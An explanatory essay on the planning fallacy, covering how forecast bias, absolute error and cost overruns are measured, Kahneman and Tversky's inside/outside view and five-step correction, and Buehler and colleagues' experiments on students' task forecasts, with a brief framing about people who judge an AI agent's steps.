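# The planning fallacy: why people underestimate the cost and duration of their plans, and what this means for people who judge an AI agent's steps

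## What the planning fallacy is and how forecast errors are measured

The planning fallacy is a common forecasting error in which people expect their own project to go to plan, although they know that most projects like it ran late or over budget. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in a 1977 report, which they published in 1979. Psychologists have since looked for it in students finishing their theses, and researchers of public works have used it to explain why railways and bridges cost more than planned.

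*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes an academic who carries home a briefcase full of work on Friday, intending to finish all of it over the weekend. The academic is often well aware of never having got past the first one or two jobs on any earlier weekend. The paper's best-known large case is the Sydney Opera House. The original estimates, made in 1957, were that it would open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

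The academic's case is better evidence of the planning fallacy than the opera house, because the academic is aware of a past record that conflicts with the forecast. The opera house figures show a very large underestimate, but not what its planners knew about earlier buildings or whether they believed their own numbers. Buehler and colleagues point out that backers of a public project may deliberately understate its cost and duration to win approval, and that new technology can turn out far harder to build than anyone expected.

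### The strict definition and the wide one

Kahneman and Tversky originally described scientists and writers who underestimate how long a project will take "even when they have considerable experience of past failures" to keep to a schedule (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *The Planning Fallacy or How I Ever Get Anything Done*, 2021). They mention a similar bias in engineers' estimates of how long power station repairs would take. They also note that people often make the error even when underestimating carries a penalty, which is a reason to doubt that wishful thinking fully explains it.

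The planning fallacy differs from plain underestimation in that the forecaster knows similar jobs have usually taken longer than planned. Suppose a couple renovating a kitchen for the first time, with no idea how long such jobs usually take, allow two weeks and need five. They have only underestimated. If instead their last three renovations each took more than twice as long as they had allowed, and they again allow two weeks, they are committing the planning fallacy. On the strict definition, this is true even if the fourth job finishes on time, because their forecast conflicts with their past experience.

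The planning fallacy also differs from ordinary optimism. Someone who is optimistic about the future in general would presumably describe past projects favorably too, but people who commit the planning fallacy are fairly negative about their record and optimistic only about the next task. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about two thirds of their previous projects later than they had expected.

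To identify the planning fallacy in the strict sense, a researcher needs a forecast, the forecaster's account of how similar work went before, and the outcome. Roger Buehler describes studies with this design in a 2019 explainer for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. University students typically admit that they finished past assignments very close to the deadline, insist that they will finish the next one well ahead of it, and then finish at the deadline again. Most records of late projects include the forecast and the outcome but not what the forecaster remembered about similar work.

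The definition of the planning fallacy covers only people's forecasts about their own projects, so it leaves open whether they make the same error when judging an AI agent's steps. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps. Some training methods reward the agent for a step according to what a person expects the step to lead to, before the result is known. That person is forecasting how a plan they didn't make will turn out.

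Dan Lovallo and Kahneman widened the term in a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article to cover people's tendency to underestimate the time, costs and risks of their plans and overestimate the benefits. Bent Flyvbjerg (2021) calls this broader version the planning fallacy "writ large" in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*.

 and describes the original idea as one about how long tasks take. The line between the two is slightly less clean than that, since Kahneman and Tversky's own passage already mentions underestimates of "duration or cost".

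Counting benefits as well as costs makes a practical difference. Suppose a port authority expects a new terminal to cost 100 million and bring in 130 million. If it costs 120 million and brings in 110 million, a planned gain of 30 million becomes a loss of 10 million, though neither forecast was very far off. Flyvbjerg argues that the two errors compound each other instead of cancelling out.

More importantly, the wide version also drops the condition about what the planner knows, so almost any business case that proves too optimistic fits it. The strict version is a claim about how forecasters treat evidence they already have, which an experiment can test. A long list of over-budget bridges is good evidence for the wide version but weak evidence for the strict one.

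### Bias, absolute error and correlation

Forecasts can be wrong in more than one way, and a lot of confusion about the planning fallacy comes from mixing these up. In an invented example, a person forecasts how many days each of four tasks will take. The error is the actual time minus the forecast, so a positive error means the task took longer than forecast.

| Task | Forecast | Actual | Error | Forecast plus 3 days | New error |
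|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 7 | −2 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 1 | 9 | −2 |
| D | 8 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 6 |

Bias is the average of the errors with their signs kept. Here it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4, or 3 days. Absolute error is the average with the signs dropped, which is also 3 days because every task ran late. Correlation measures how closely the outcomes rise and fall with the forecasts, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. For these four tasks it is 0.91.

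The forecaster put the tasks in the right order but was too optimistic about every one. Forecasts can correlate highly with actual times and still all be too low. For example, someone who always forecasts half the true time would have a perfect correlation of 1 but never finish on schedule.

If the forecaster learns about the bias and adds three days to every forecast, as in the last two columns, the errors become −2, −2, −2 and 6, and the bias is zero. The absolute error is still 3 days, because the correction reduces the error on task D by three days but adds one day to the error on each of the other three tasks, whose forecasts were nearly right and are now too long. The correlation also stays the same, because adding the same number to every forecast cannot change it. A correction of one day would reduce the absolute error to 2 days but leave a bias of 2 days.

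Task D causes the problem, and tasks like it are common. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) observe that a job forecast to take two hours can overrun by six hours but cannot finish six hours early. A few long overruns can therefore raise the average error even when most errors are small.

Buehler and colleagues found a pattern close to the invented example in their first study, in which they asked psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days, a bias of 21.6 days. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. The researchers also asked the students for a forecast that assumed everything went as badly as possible. The bias of these worst-case forecasts was only 6.9 days, but their absolute error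 was 23.2 days, hardly different from the 22.6 days for the best estimates.

Absolute error is average lateness plus average earliness, and bias is average lateness minus average earliness. The best-guess forecasts had about 22 days of lateness per student and half a day of earliness, while the pessimistic forecasts had about 15 days of lateness and 8 of earliness. The pessimistic forecasts therefore had less bias but about the same absolute error, because lateness fell by roughly as much as earliness rose. These averages leave out four students who had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters after the survey, so the true bias of the best-guess forecasts was larger than 21.6 days.

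Which measure matters depends on who is using the forecast. A ministry that pays for two hundred projects out of one fund can tolerate large errors as long as they cancel out, so it should care mostly about bias. A student with a single thesis has no other projects to offset a bad forecast. For someone choosing which of several jobs to start first, it may do no harm if every forecast is too short, as long as the forecasts put the jobs in the right order.

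Forecasts can have zero bias and still be inaccurate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of two projects, one forecast 10% too high and the other 10% too low. The bias is zero because the errors cancel out, but the average error, ignoring direction, is 10%.

### Working time and completion date

"How long will it take?" can refer to the hours a person will spend working on a task or the date the task will be finished. Suppose a consultant expects a memo to take ten hours and to be ready by Friday. The forecast of working time is correct, but a client calls on Wednesday, a child falls ill, and the memo goes out a week late.

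Studies of completion dates and studies of the amount of work a task requires give different results. The thesis study and the assignments in Buehler's explainer were about completion dates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, whose book is mainly about the amount of work, reviewed the research and found no general tendency to forecast too little time or too much. The typical error was 20 to 30%, in either direction.

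This does not quite refute the planning fallacy. Many of the tasks in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review were short laboratory exercises, which they warn leave little room for the unexpected problems that make real work run late. Forecast errors also varied with task size. Software development is notorious for delays, but most of the data from that field came from small tasks, for which people made unbiased forecasts or even allowed too much time. Projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%.

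Part of the gap is probably the difference between forecasting working hours and forecasting a completion date. A completion date also depends on everything else the person will do in the meantime, which a plan for the task usually leaves out. So a study that finds accurate forecasts of working time doesn't contradict one that finds optimistic forecasts of completion dates. A claim that people underestimate "time" is hard to assess without knowing which of the two the researchers measured.

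### Cost overrun and the baseline

The usual measure of error in a cost forecast is the cost overrun, which is actual cost minus estimated cost, divided by estimated cost. A project estimated at 100 million with a final cost of 130 million has an overrun of 30%. Both costs have to be in constant prices, meaning the prices of a single year. If construction prices rose by 30% between the estimate and the final bill, this project had no overrun.

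The harder choice is which estimate to use as the baseline. A large project has many estimates, made at stages from the first proposal, through the decision to build, to the signing of contracts, and they usually become more accurate as the design is settled.

The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. The Betuweroute, a freight railway of about 160 kilometres between the port of Rotterdam and its hinterland, opened in 2007 at a final cost of 4.663 billion euros. According to *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (2013), the overrun was 12.7% against the estimate of 1996, when the government formally decided to build, and 64.6% against the estimate of 1992. Those percentages imply estimates of roughly 4.1 billion and 2.8 billion euros. Most of the growth in cost therefore came before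 the formal decision, and the 12.7% figure leaves it out.

The argument for treating 1992 as the year of the decision is that the government started a formal planning procedure for the line that year, after which it could no longer realistically back out. That would put the real decision four years before the official one. The same comparison for the HSL-South, the Dutch high-speed passenger line, gives overruns of 110% and 404%.

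Overruns from successive stages compound. The Betuweroute estimate grew by about 46% from 1992 to 1996, and the cost rose another 12.7% after that, for a total overrun of 64.6% (1.46 × 1.127 is about 1.646). *Different Cost Performance* (2013) similarly separates overruns between the formal decision and the start of construction from those during construction, since a project can have a large overrun in the first period and little or none in the second.

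Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, measure overruns against the estimate at the formal decision to build, because they want to know how well informed the decision makers were, and later estimates cannot have informed that decision. Project managers tend to disagree. In *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003), the managers of two Scandinavian sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, object that the baseline should be a later budget that their companies had taken responsibility for and that included design changes approved by politicians. The overruns would then have been substantially lower.

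The managers have a point if the question is how well they ran the construction. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) accept the budget at contracting as the right baseline for judging contractors, but use the estimate at the decision to build for judging decisions. The earlier baseline is better for studying the planning fallacy, because the fallacy concerns what people believed when they committed themselves, and by the time the contracts are signed the estimate already includes some of the bad news.

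## 1977 to 1979: Kahneman and Tversky's explanation and their five-step correction

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) gives the planning fallacy only a few paragraphs. The report, sponsored by the US Defense Department's research agency, is about how an analyst can get better forecasts from an expert. Most of it deals with two other errors: experts make predictions that are too extreme, and they give ranges that are too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky attribute all three errors largely to the habit of giving too little weight to how similar cases turned out.

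### Singular and distributional information

A forecaster can have singular information, which is about the case itself, and distributional information, which is about the outcomes of similar cases. When a publisher estimates the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional. For a building project, the drawings, the crew and the order of work are singular, and the time that similar buildings took is distributional.

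Kahneman and Tversky call it the internal approach when someone forecasts from the details of the plan, and the external approach when someone starts from the outcomes of similar projects. Their later report, *Variants of Uncertainty* (1981), uses the more familiar names, inside view and outside view.

Forecasters have to take the inside view when there are hardly any similar cases. The 1977 report's example is predicting the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. But Kahneman and Tversky argue that people take the inside view even when they have plenty of distributional information, and that this causes the planning fallacy. Their evidence came from their own earlier experiments, such as those in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, where both naive and statistically sophisticated people predicted from their impression of a case and largely ignored how common each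 outcome was. In one task, people guessed a person's occupation from a short, unreliable personality sketch. That task is quite different from scheduling a building, so in 1977 the link to planning was a plausible extension of the experiments and not a result of them.

Under this explanation, outsiders can make the same error, because anyone who judges a plan by its details is taking the inside view, whether or not they wrote it. Most of the forecasters in the 1977 report are judging somebody else's work, such as an editor reading a manuscript, a banker assessing a small business, or a counselor predicting how a student will do. Kahneman and Tversky say that being intensely involved in a case, or knowing it in detail, makes it seem more unique, and so makes it harder to see that past cases are relevant. An outsider is usually less involved, which should help, but may have studied the plan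 just as closely. The report contains no comparison of planners and outsiders.

### Why a detailed plan leads to an underestimate

Kahneman and Tversky use the example of a building project that will finish on time only if materials arrive on schedule, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be substantial. They give no figures, but suppose a schedule depends on twenty conditions, each 95% likely to hold. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the schedule slips about 64% of the time. For a 90% chance of finishing on time, each condition would have to be about 99.5% likely.

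Real conditions are rarely independent. A wet winter can delay both the deliveries and the roofing. If setbacks tend to occur together like this, the chance that everything goes right is higher than 36%, but it can't be higher than 95%, the chance of each condition on its own.

The arithmetic also doesn't prove that people underestimate, because someone who did the calculation, even roughly, could set a later date. Kahneman and Tversky claim that people's intuitions don't take proper account of it, and cite a 1973 study by Bar-Hillel on how people judge the probability of compound events. The list of conditions is never complete, either. Experts often assume normal operating conditions without saying so, and their forecasts then leave out the possibility of a war or a depression.

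According to Kahneman and Tversky, planners who add time for slippage rarely add enough, because of anchoring, the tendency to keep later judgments too close to a first number. Suppose a planner's schedule adds up to eight months, but similar projects took fourteen on average. The planner adds two months to the eight for safety without looking at the fourteen, and so doesn't realize that two is far too few.

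Kahneman and Tversky's remark that people underestimate even when they are penalized for it is the weakest-supported part of their account. They give no source for it, and the only planning study they cite is Kidd's, from 1970, on power station repairs. *The Use of Subjective Probability Estimates in Assessing Project Completion Times* (1969), a related paper on maintenance jobs, found little evidence that estimates became more accurate before work started, although people often revised them. That fits the idea that going over the same plan again doesn't help much, but it is not evidence about penalties.

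A penalty would not rule out other motives. A contractor who pays a fine for each late week may still promise a short schedule because an honest one would lose the contract.

### Asking for the overrun instead of the cost

Kahneman and Tversky also thought that the wording of a question affects which view people take. If a manager asks an expert what a new product will cost to develop, the expert will probably break the project into parts and add up their costs. If the manager asks by what percentage the cost will exceed the current budget, the expert is more likely to think of how far other products went over. The two questions are equivalent, since a cost of 13 million is 30% over a budget of 10 million.

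The percentage also makes it easier to compare different kinds of project. The cost of a new engine is a poor guide to the cost of a new drug, but their percentage overruns may be comparable because they depend partly on how realistic the planners are. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that planners' realism has common causes across many kinds of project. They didn't test whether changing the question improves forecasts.

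### The five-step correction

The correction addresses the report's main subject, predictions that are too extreme. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, an editor reads a manuscript and finds it more impressive than 95% of recent books of its type. The editor would probably predict sales in the top 5%. That would be right only if first impressions predicted sales perfectly. If they didn't predict sales at all, the editor's best guess for every manuscript would be the average sales of such books. In practice, the best guess is between the two, and the harder sales are to predict, the closer it should be to the average.

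Their procedure for finding that point has five steps, which an analyst takes the expert through:

1. Choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with. For a book this could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. A wide class gives more data but may contain cases too different to be useful. A narrow one may be too small, and the new case may fall outside anything in it.
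2. Assess the distribution of outcomes in that class. The analyst needs the average and some idea of the spread, for example the proportion of books that sell more than 15,000 copies. If there are no statistics, the expert estimates these too.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate based on the details of the case. The expert doesn't try to correct it at this stage.
4. Assess predictability, meaning the correlation between predictions of this kind and the outcomes.
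5. Correct the estimate by moving it toward the class average.

The fourth step, estimating the correlation between predictions and outcomes, is the hardest. Records of past predictions would give the correlation directly, but often there are none. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could tell which of two cases would have the higher outcome. If that proportion is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for the correlation. It is 0 for someone who is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 1 for someone who is always right. For an expert who picks correctly in 70% of pairs, it is 0.4. They warn that experts will tend to overestimate how often they would be right, because outcomes look more predictable in hindsight and people remember the times when a strong first impression proved right.

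The formula for the fifth step is:

corrected estimate = class average + correlation × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose similar projects took 14 months on average, the expert's guess for the new one is 8 months, and the correlation is 0.4. The guess is 6 months below the average. The formula keeps 0.4 of that gap, or 2.4 months, so the corrected estimate is 14 − 2.4 = 11.6 months. The estimate would be 14 months if the correlation were 0 and 8 months if it were 1.

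The corrected estimate is still very uncertain. Kahneman and Tversky give a second formula, valid under standard statistical assumptions, that multiplies the range for the class by the square root of 1 minus the square of the correlation to get the range for a single case. With a correlation of 0.4, the multiplier is 0.92. If the durations of the middle 90% of similar projects span 20 months, the range for this one should still span more than 18. Many of their students found this hard to believe, because a correlation of 0.4 seems like it should narrow the range by much more than 8%.

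An expert might object that forecasts made this way stay close to the average and almost never identify an exceptional case. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a forecaster who makes mistakes can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good. The expert can still keep the original estimate, adopt the corrected one or choose a value in between.

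### How much of the planning fallacy the formula removes

When predictions are too extreme, high ones tend to be too high and low ones too low. The planning fallacy is an error in one direction, underestimation, so the formula removes only part of it.

In the example above, suppose the expert guesses about 8 months for every project of this type. Then the guess of 8 is no evidence that this project will be quicker than usual, and the best forecast is 14 months. The formula gives 11.6 because it treats the whole gap between 8 and 14 as information about the project, when the gap comes from the expert's usual optimism.

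The same thing happens with real figures. Putting the students' average forecast from the thesis study by Buehler and colleagues into the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 38.9 days. That would have reduced the bias only from 21.6 days to 16.6, even with a class average taken from the same theses the students were forecasting. A high correlation makes this worse, because the formula then gives more weight to the forecasts, even if they are all too low.

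Kahneman and Tversky include a check that could catch the problem, though they offer it as a way to show a doubtful expert that a guess was too extreme. The analyst asks what proportion of past cases would have made a stronger impression than this one, and what proportion had a higher outcome than the expert predicts. If the two proportions are about equal, the expert has matched the prediction to the impression, and the formula applies. For a project, the questions would be how many similar projects looked more promising, and how many finished in less than 8 months. If half looked more promising but only one in twenty finished that fast, the expert is being optimistic about an ordinary project. Kahneman and Tversky don't give a correction for that case. A sensible one would be to ignore the 8-month estimate and ask where this project ranks among the others. The percentile method that governments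 later adopted for public projects also avoids the problem, because it adds a margin based on past overruns.

Kahneman and Tversky had used their procedures enough to know they were feasible, but wrote that they "have not been subjected to systematic evaluation" and offered them as suggestions for better practice. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, later stated that experiments had shown reference class forecasting to be more accurate than conventional methods. He listed the 1979 journal version of the report among his sources for this, but the 1977 original contains no such experiment.

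### The curriculum team

The best-known illustration of the outside view is a story from Kahneman's own life. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. It included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum specialist and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from one of his books, that the team had met every Friday for about a year and had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the education ministry. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

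He then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When asked to compare this team with the others, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years, by which time Kahneman had left, and the textbook was never used.

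The details vary between tellings. In the earliest version here, from May 1981, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that the estimates ran from 18 months to three years, that most of the other teams had failed, and that the rest had taken between five and nine years. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which the LessWrong post *kahnemans planning anecdote* quotes at length, already gives the figures of 40% and seven to ten years. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, from a class he taught in 2007, Kahneman admitted that he had told the story so often that he no longer knew "whether I remember the story or the event".

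Other records confirm the outline. Ruth Beyth-Marom, the textbook's first author, was the curriculum's project manager from 1976 to 1980, according to her CV (The Open University of Israel, 2010), which dates the Hebrew textbook to 1983. An English adaptation, *An Elementary Approach to Thinking Under Uncertainty* by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein (1982), came out in October 1982, so a Hebrew text probably existed by then. If the meeting took place in 1976, the year Kahneman and Lovallo give for the project, the textbook probably took closer to six years than eight, which is still more than twice the longest estimate in most versions of the story.

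"Never used" also needs some qualification, because some pupils evidently took the course, even if the printed book went unused. The Hebrew book's preface, which Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein reproduce, includes thanks to five junior high school teachers who taught the subject long before the textbook was ready, and *A curriculum to improve thinking under uncertainty* (Beyth-Marom and Dekel, 1983) describes a small-scale evaluation.

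Fox knew how other teams had fared and still wrote down an estimate of about two years, which is the planning fallacy in the strict sense. When someone at the 2007 class suggested that Fox had been tactful, Kahneman replied that Fox hadn't made the connection between those teams and his own. Tact is a less likely explanation, though still possible, because everyone wrote down their estimate before any discussion. So the story is reasonable evidence that an expert can have the relevant distributional information and fail to use it.

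It is much weaker evidence that the outside view gives accurate forecasts. Fox gave his figures from memory, based on an unknown number of teams. People are also more likely to retell a story in which the gloomy forecast came true than one in which the team finished early. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the outcome "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view.

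## 1994 to 1995: experiments on students' own tasks

Kahneman's story about the textbook is a single case. To find out how common the pattern is, a researcher has to record people's forecasts in advance and wait for the outcomes. Buehler and colleagues did this with students in four studies, which came out of Buehler's doctoral work at the University of Waterloo in Canada. A fifth study dealt with forecasts by outside observers. They had little earlier research to build on, mainly Kidd's study of engineers and laboratory research in which people planned errands around an imaginary town. The people planning errands overestimated how much they could fit in, and continued to do so after repeated feedback.

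In all four studies, students finished later on average than they had forecast:

| Study | Task | Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Bias (days) | Finished by forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 21.6 | 29.7% |
| 2 | Academic task | 5.8 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 37.1% |
| 2 | Non-academic task | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 42.5% |
| 3 | School project | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 43.6% |
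| 4 | Computer assignment (control group) | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 29.3% |

In Studies 1 to 3, the averages leave out tasks that students hadn't finished when the researchers last checked, so the true bias was somewhat larger. The percentages include those tasks as late.

### Theses and everyday tasks

For Study 1, an interviewer phoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of their thesis course, and the course coordinator recorded when each student submitted the thesis. The researchers wanted a hard test, so they chose a task that mattered a great deal to the students and was nearly done. The students had good reason to think about when they would finish and fairly little left to forecast.

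Besides a best guess and a worst-case date, each student gave a date assuming that everything went as well as it possibly could. These best-case dates were on average 27.4 days away and the worst-case dates 48.6 days, so the average best guess of 33.9 days was much closer to the best case. Only 18 of the 37 students beat their worst-case date, which nearly everyone should do.

A thesis is an odd task for studying the planning fallacy, though, because few undergraduates have written one before, so they have little experience of similar work to disregard. The students may also have given optimistic dates to impress the interviewer.

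Study 2 dealt with both problems. The researchers asked 104 students to name two tasks they meant to finish in the next week, one for their courses and one unrelated to them, such as fixing a bicycle or writing to a friend. They told about half the students that the study was meant to check how accurate their forecasts were, and told the rest only that it was about student activities. If students had been giving hopeful dates to look good, the ones who knew about the check should have been more careful, but their forecasts were just as optimistic.

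The students also seemed to believe their forecasts. On average they were 74% sure of finishing the academic task by the date they gave, and 70% sure for the other task. More confident students were more likely to be right, but the correlations were weak, at 0.29 and 0.23. In Study 3, confidence averaged 84% and was not significantly related to whether students finished on time.

Study 2 probably exaggerates the bias because the students had to name tasks that they intended to finish within a week. Their forecasts could hardly go much beyond seven days, but the tasks could take any length of time. Even if a student's forecasts were right on average, the study would pick up more that were too short than too long, because a task is more likely to look like a one-week job when its forecast is too short. Study 3 had a similar limit of two weeks. In Studies 1 and 4 the researchers chose the task,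 so this can't explain the bias there.

For the 62 students in Study 2 who had a deadline for their academic task, the deadline was a much better guide to when they would finish than their own forecasts. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Four in five met the deadline, but fewer than two in five met their own forecast. Deadlines correlated strongly with finishing times (0.82) but only weakly with forecasts (0.23).

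Students in Study 3 reported their deadlines before making their forecasts, rather than afterward as in Study 2, and the correlation between deadlines and forecasts rose to 0.87. The bias was also much smaller, at about one day. That may be partly because the students had just written down the due date, although the tasks and the students also differed between the studies.

### Dates given with 50%, 75% and 99% confidence

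The same three psychologists published a related result in 1995. According to the LessWrong post *Planning Fallacy*, which cites their paper, they asked students for dates by which their academic projects had a 50%, 75% and 99% chance of being done. 13% of the students finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. If the students had judged their chances correctly, about half would have finished by the 50% date and nearly all by the 99% date.

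The students seem to have set their 50% dates too early, which is bias, and spaced their dates too closely, which is overconfidence. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, when half should have, and the share who had finished rose by only 32 percentage points between the 50% and 99% dates, when it should have risen by 49.

The post doesn't give the number of students or the length of their projects, so it is hard to tell how precise the figures are. They fit Study 1, where 49% of students finished by their worst-case date. Students asked for a date they were nearly certain to meet were apparently about as cautious as those asked for a worst-case date, and both groups were far too optimistic.

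### What students thought about while forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky had argued that people take the inside view even when they know how similar projects went. Study 3 tested this by having 78 students say every thought that came to mind into a tape recorder while they filled in a questionnaire. In it, they described a school project, gave its deadline and forecast when they would finish. The recordings were audible for 67 students, who produced 247 thoughts. Two raters who didn't know the hypotheses sorted these thoughts into categories.

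On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday. Only 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past experience, mostly past success. Past problems made up about 1%, as did other people's experiences. One student who did mention past problems said, "I never have completed something when I really wanted to."

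This pattern fits the inside view, but people's reports of their thoughts are incomplete. Deadlines made up only 15% of the thoughts in Study 3, though the forecasts followed them closely. Study 4 gives stronger evidence that such reports leave out influences on the forecast. The researchers set deadlines at random, and students given two weeks forecast 7.9 days, while those given one week forecast 3.9. Only 4% of the students mentioned the deadline when listing their thoughts. Past experience may also affect forecasts without being mentioned.

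The students in Study 4 also reported how close to the deadline they usually finished, which gives a separate check on whether they used past experience in their forecasts. These reports did not correlate significantly with the forecasts. Students who usually finished at the last minute predicted much the same dates as students who usually finished early, so they presumably weren't drawing on past experience without mentioning it.

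In Study 3, students who finished on time had devoted 12% of their thoughts to past experience, compared with 5% for the others. The difference was not significant because so few thoughts overall were about the past, so the study could not show that thinking about the past improves forecasts.

### How students explained earlier lateness

People can also remember a late project but decide that it is irrelevant to the current one. Buehler and colleagues return to the academic with the full briefcase, who might blame last weekend's failure on a visit from the in-laws. With the in-laws away this weekend, the academic sees no reason the work won't get done.

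To test this, they asked the students in Study 3 to recall and explain a time when they had finished a project later than expected and a time when a friend had. Raters scored the explanations on seven-point scales. They rated the causes students gave for their own lateness as more temporary than those they gave for the friend's (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to that one project (4.2 against 3.6). The students also tended to blame other people and circumstances more for their own lateness, but that difference was small and just short of statistical significance.

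These differences could have arisen without bias. The students chose which episodes to describe, and may have picked unusual ones for themselves. They also knew more about what had gone wrong in their own case. A student knows that the printer broke, but may know only that a friend was late again. Still, if people see a friend's lateness as a lasting habit, they might give past delays more weight when judging the friend's next plan than when making their own.

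In Study 4, all the students explained the timing of the same assignment. As before, those who finished later than they had forecast gave more temporary and more specific reasons than those who finished on time, but this time they didn't blame outside causes significantly more. The researchers point out that the explanations may have been true, since people with stable lives may both finish on time and have stable reasons for doing so.

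### Linking the past to the present task

Study 4 is the most informative of the four because the researchers changed what students thought about before forecasting. They assigned 123 students the same computer tutorial, which took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. They secretly had the computer record when each student finished.

The students fell into three groups at random:

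- The control group forecast a finishing time and only afterwards answered questions about past assignments.
- The recall group answered those questions first. They estimated what share of their earlier short assignments they had finished four or more days before the deadline, three days before, and so on, and then summed up when they typically finished. The instructions told them to keep this in mind when forecasting.
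- The recall-relevant group did the same and then answered two more questions. They worked out the date on which they would finish this assignment if they finished it as close to the deadline as usual, and they described a plausible way that could happen, based on their past experience.

| | Control | Recall | Recall-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (days) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual (days) | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
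| Bias (days) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Absolute error (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Correlation of forecast and actual | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Finished by forecast date | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Remembering the past made no significant difference on its own. The recall group had just written that they typically finished about a day before the deadline, but they still forecast dates well before the deadline. Like Seymour Fox in Kahneman's story, they had the relevant information but made little use of it. In the recall-relevant group, the bias almost disappeared, and the share of students who finished on time was twice that of the control group.

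People who cite this study often leave out the absolute error. It was about the same in all three groups, for the same reason as with the worst-case thesis dates. The figures work out to about 1.55 days of lateness and 0.25 days of earliness per student in the control group, and about 1.0 and 0.9 in the recall-relevant group. The extra questions moved the dates later overall but didn't help individual students see whether their own date was too early. The correlation looks higher in the recall-relevant group, but not significantly. Still, a student who promises a date to a partner on a joint project is better off with a 60% chance of keeping the promise than a 29% chance.

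It is unclear why the extra questions worked. Only one in eight students in the recall-relevant group mentioned past experience when listing their thoughts, and the group's forecasts didn't follow the students' own records. The researchers suggest that the exercise may have made students more cautious in general. They also acknowledge that describing a slower way of doing the assignment might have worked without any reference to the past, but no group did only that. Anchoring is another possibility, since the students had just written down a late date, but then those who wrote later dates should have made later forecasts.

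### Why copying the past would have been too pessimistic

Students in Study 4 would have made worse forecasts if they had ignored their plans and assumed they would finish as close to the deadline as usual.

The students remembered finishing assignments an average of 1.3 days before the deadline. A forecast based on that average would be 5.7 days for a one-week deadline and 12.7 days for a two-week deadline. Across the three groups, the students forecast an average of 3.9 days for the one-week deadline and took 4.3. For the two-week deadline, they forecast 7.9 days and took 9.1. Their own forecasts were therefore too short by 0.4 and 1.2 days, while forecasts based on the remembered average would have been too long by 1.4 and 3.6 days, a bias about three times as large in the opposite direction.

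The students were therefore right to expect to improve on their past record, but they improved less than they expected. Under the strict definition, many of them committed the planning fallacy because their forecasts conflicted with what they knew about their past work. Yet their forecasts would have been less accurate if they had followed that knowledge. Buehler and colleagues write that they don't know why the students finished so much earlier than they remembered doing before. The students may have misremembered, or a one-hour tutorial may have been easier to finish quickly than the assignments they had in mind.

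In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, the reference class was probably wrong. When the past tasks are more like the new one, predicting the same result as before can be very accurate. *Planning Fallacy* describes a later study by Buehler's group in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar past tasks, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too.

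*Knowledge of Previous Tasks* reports experiments in which telling people how long they had just spent on a task helped them predict the duration of the next one only when it was the same task. This supports the idea that the match between the past task and the new one matters. The tasks were short and people predicted working time, so the result doesn't carry over directly to finishing dates. But it does count against the view that people go wrong simply because they ignore the past, since drawing on experience of a different task may not help them.

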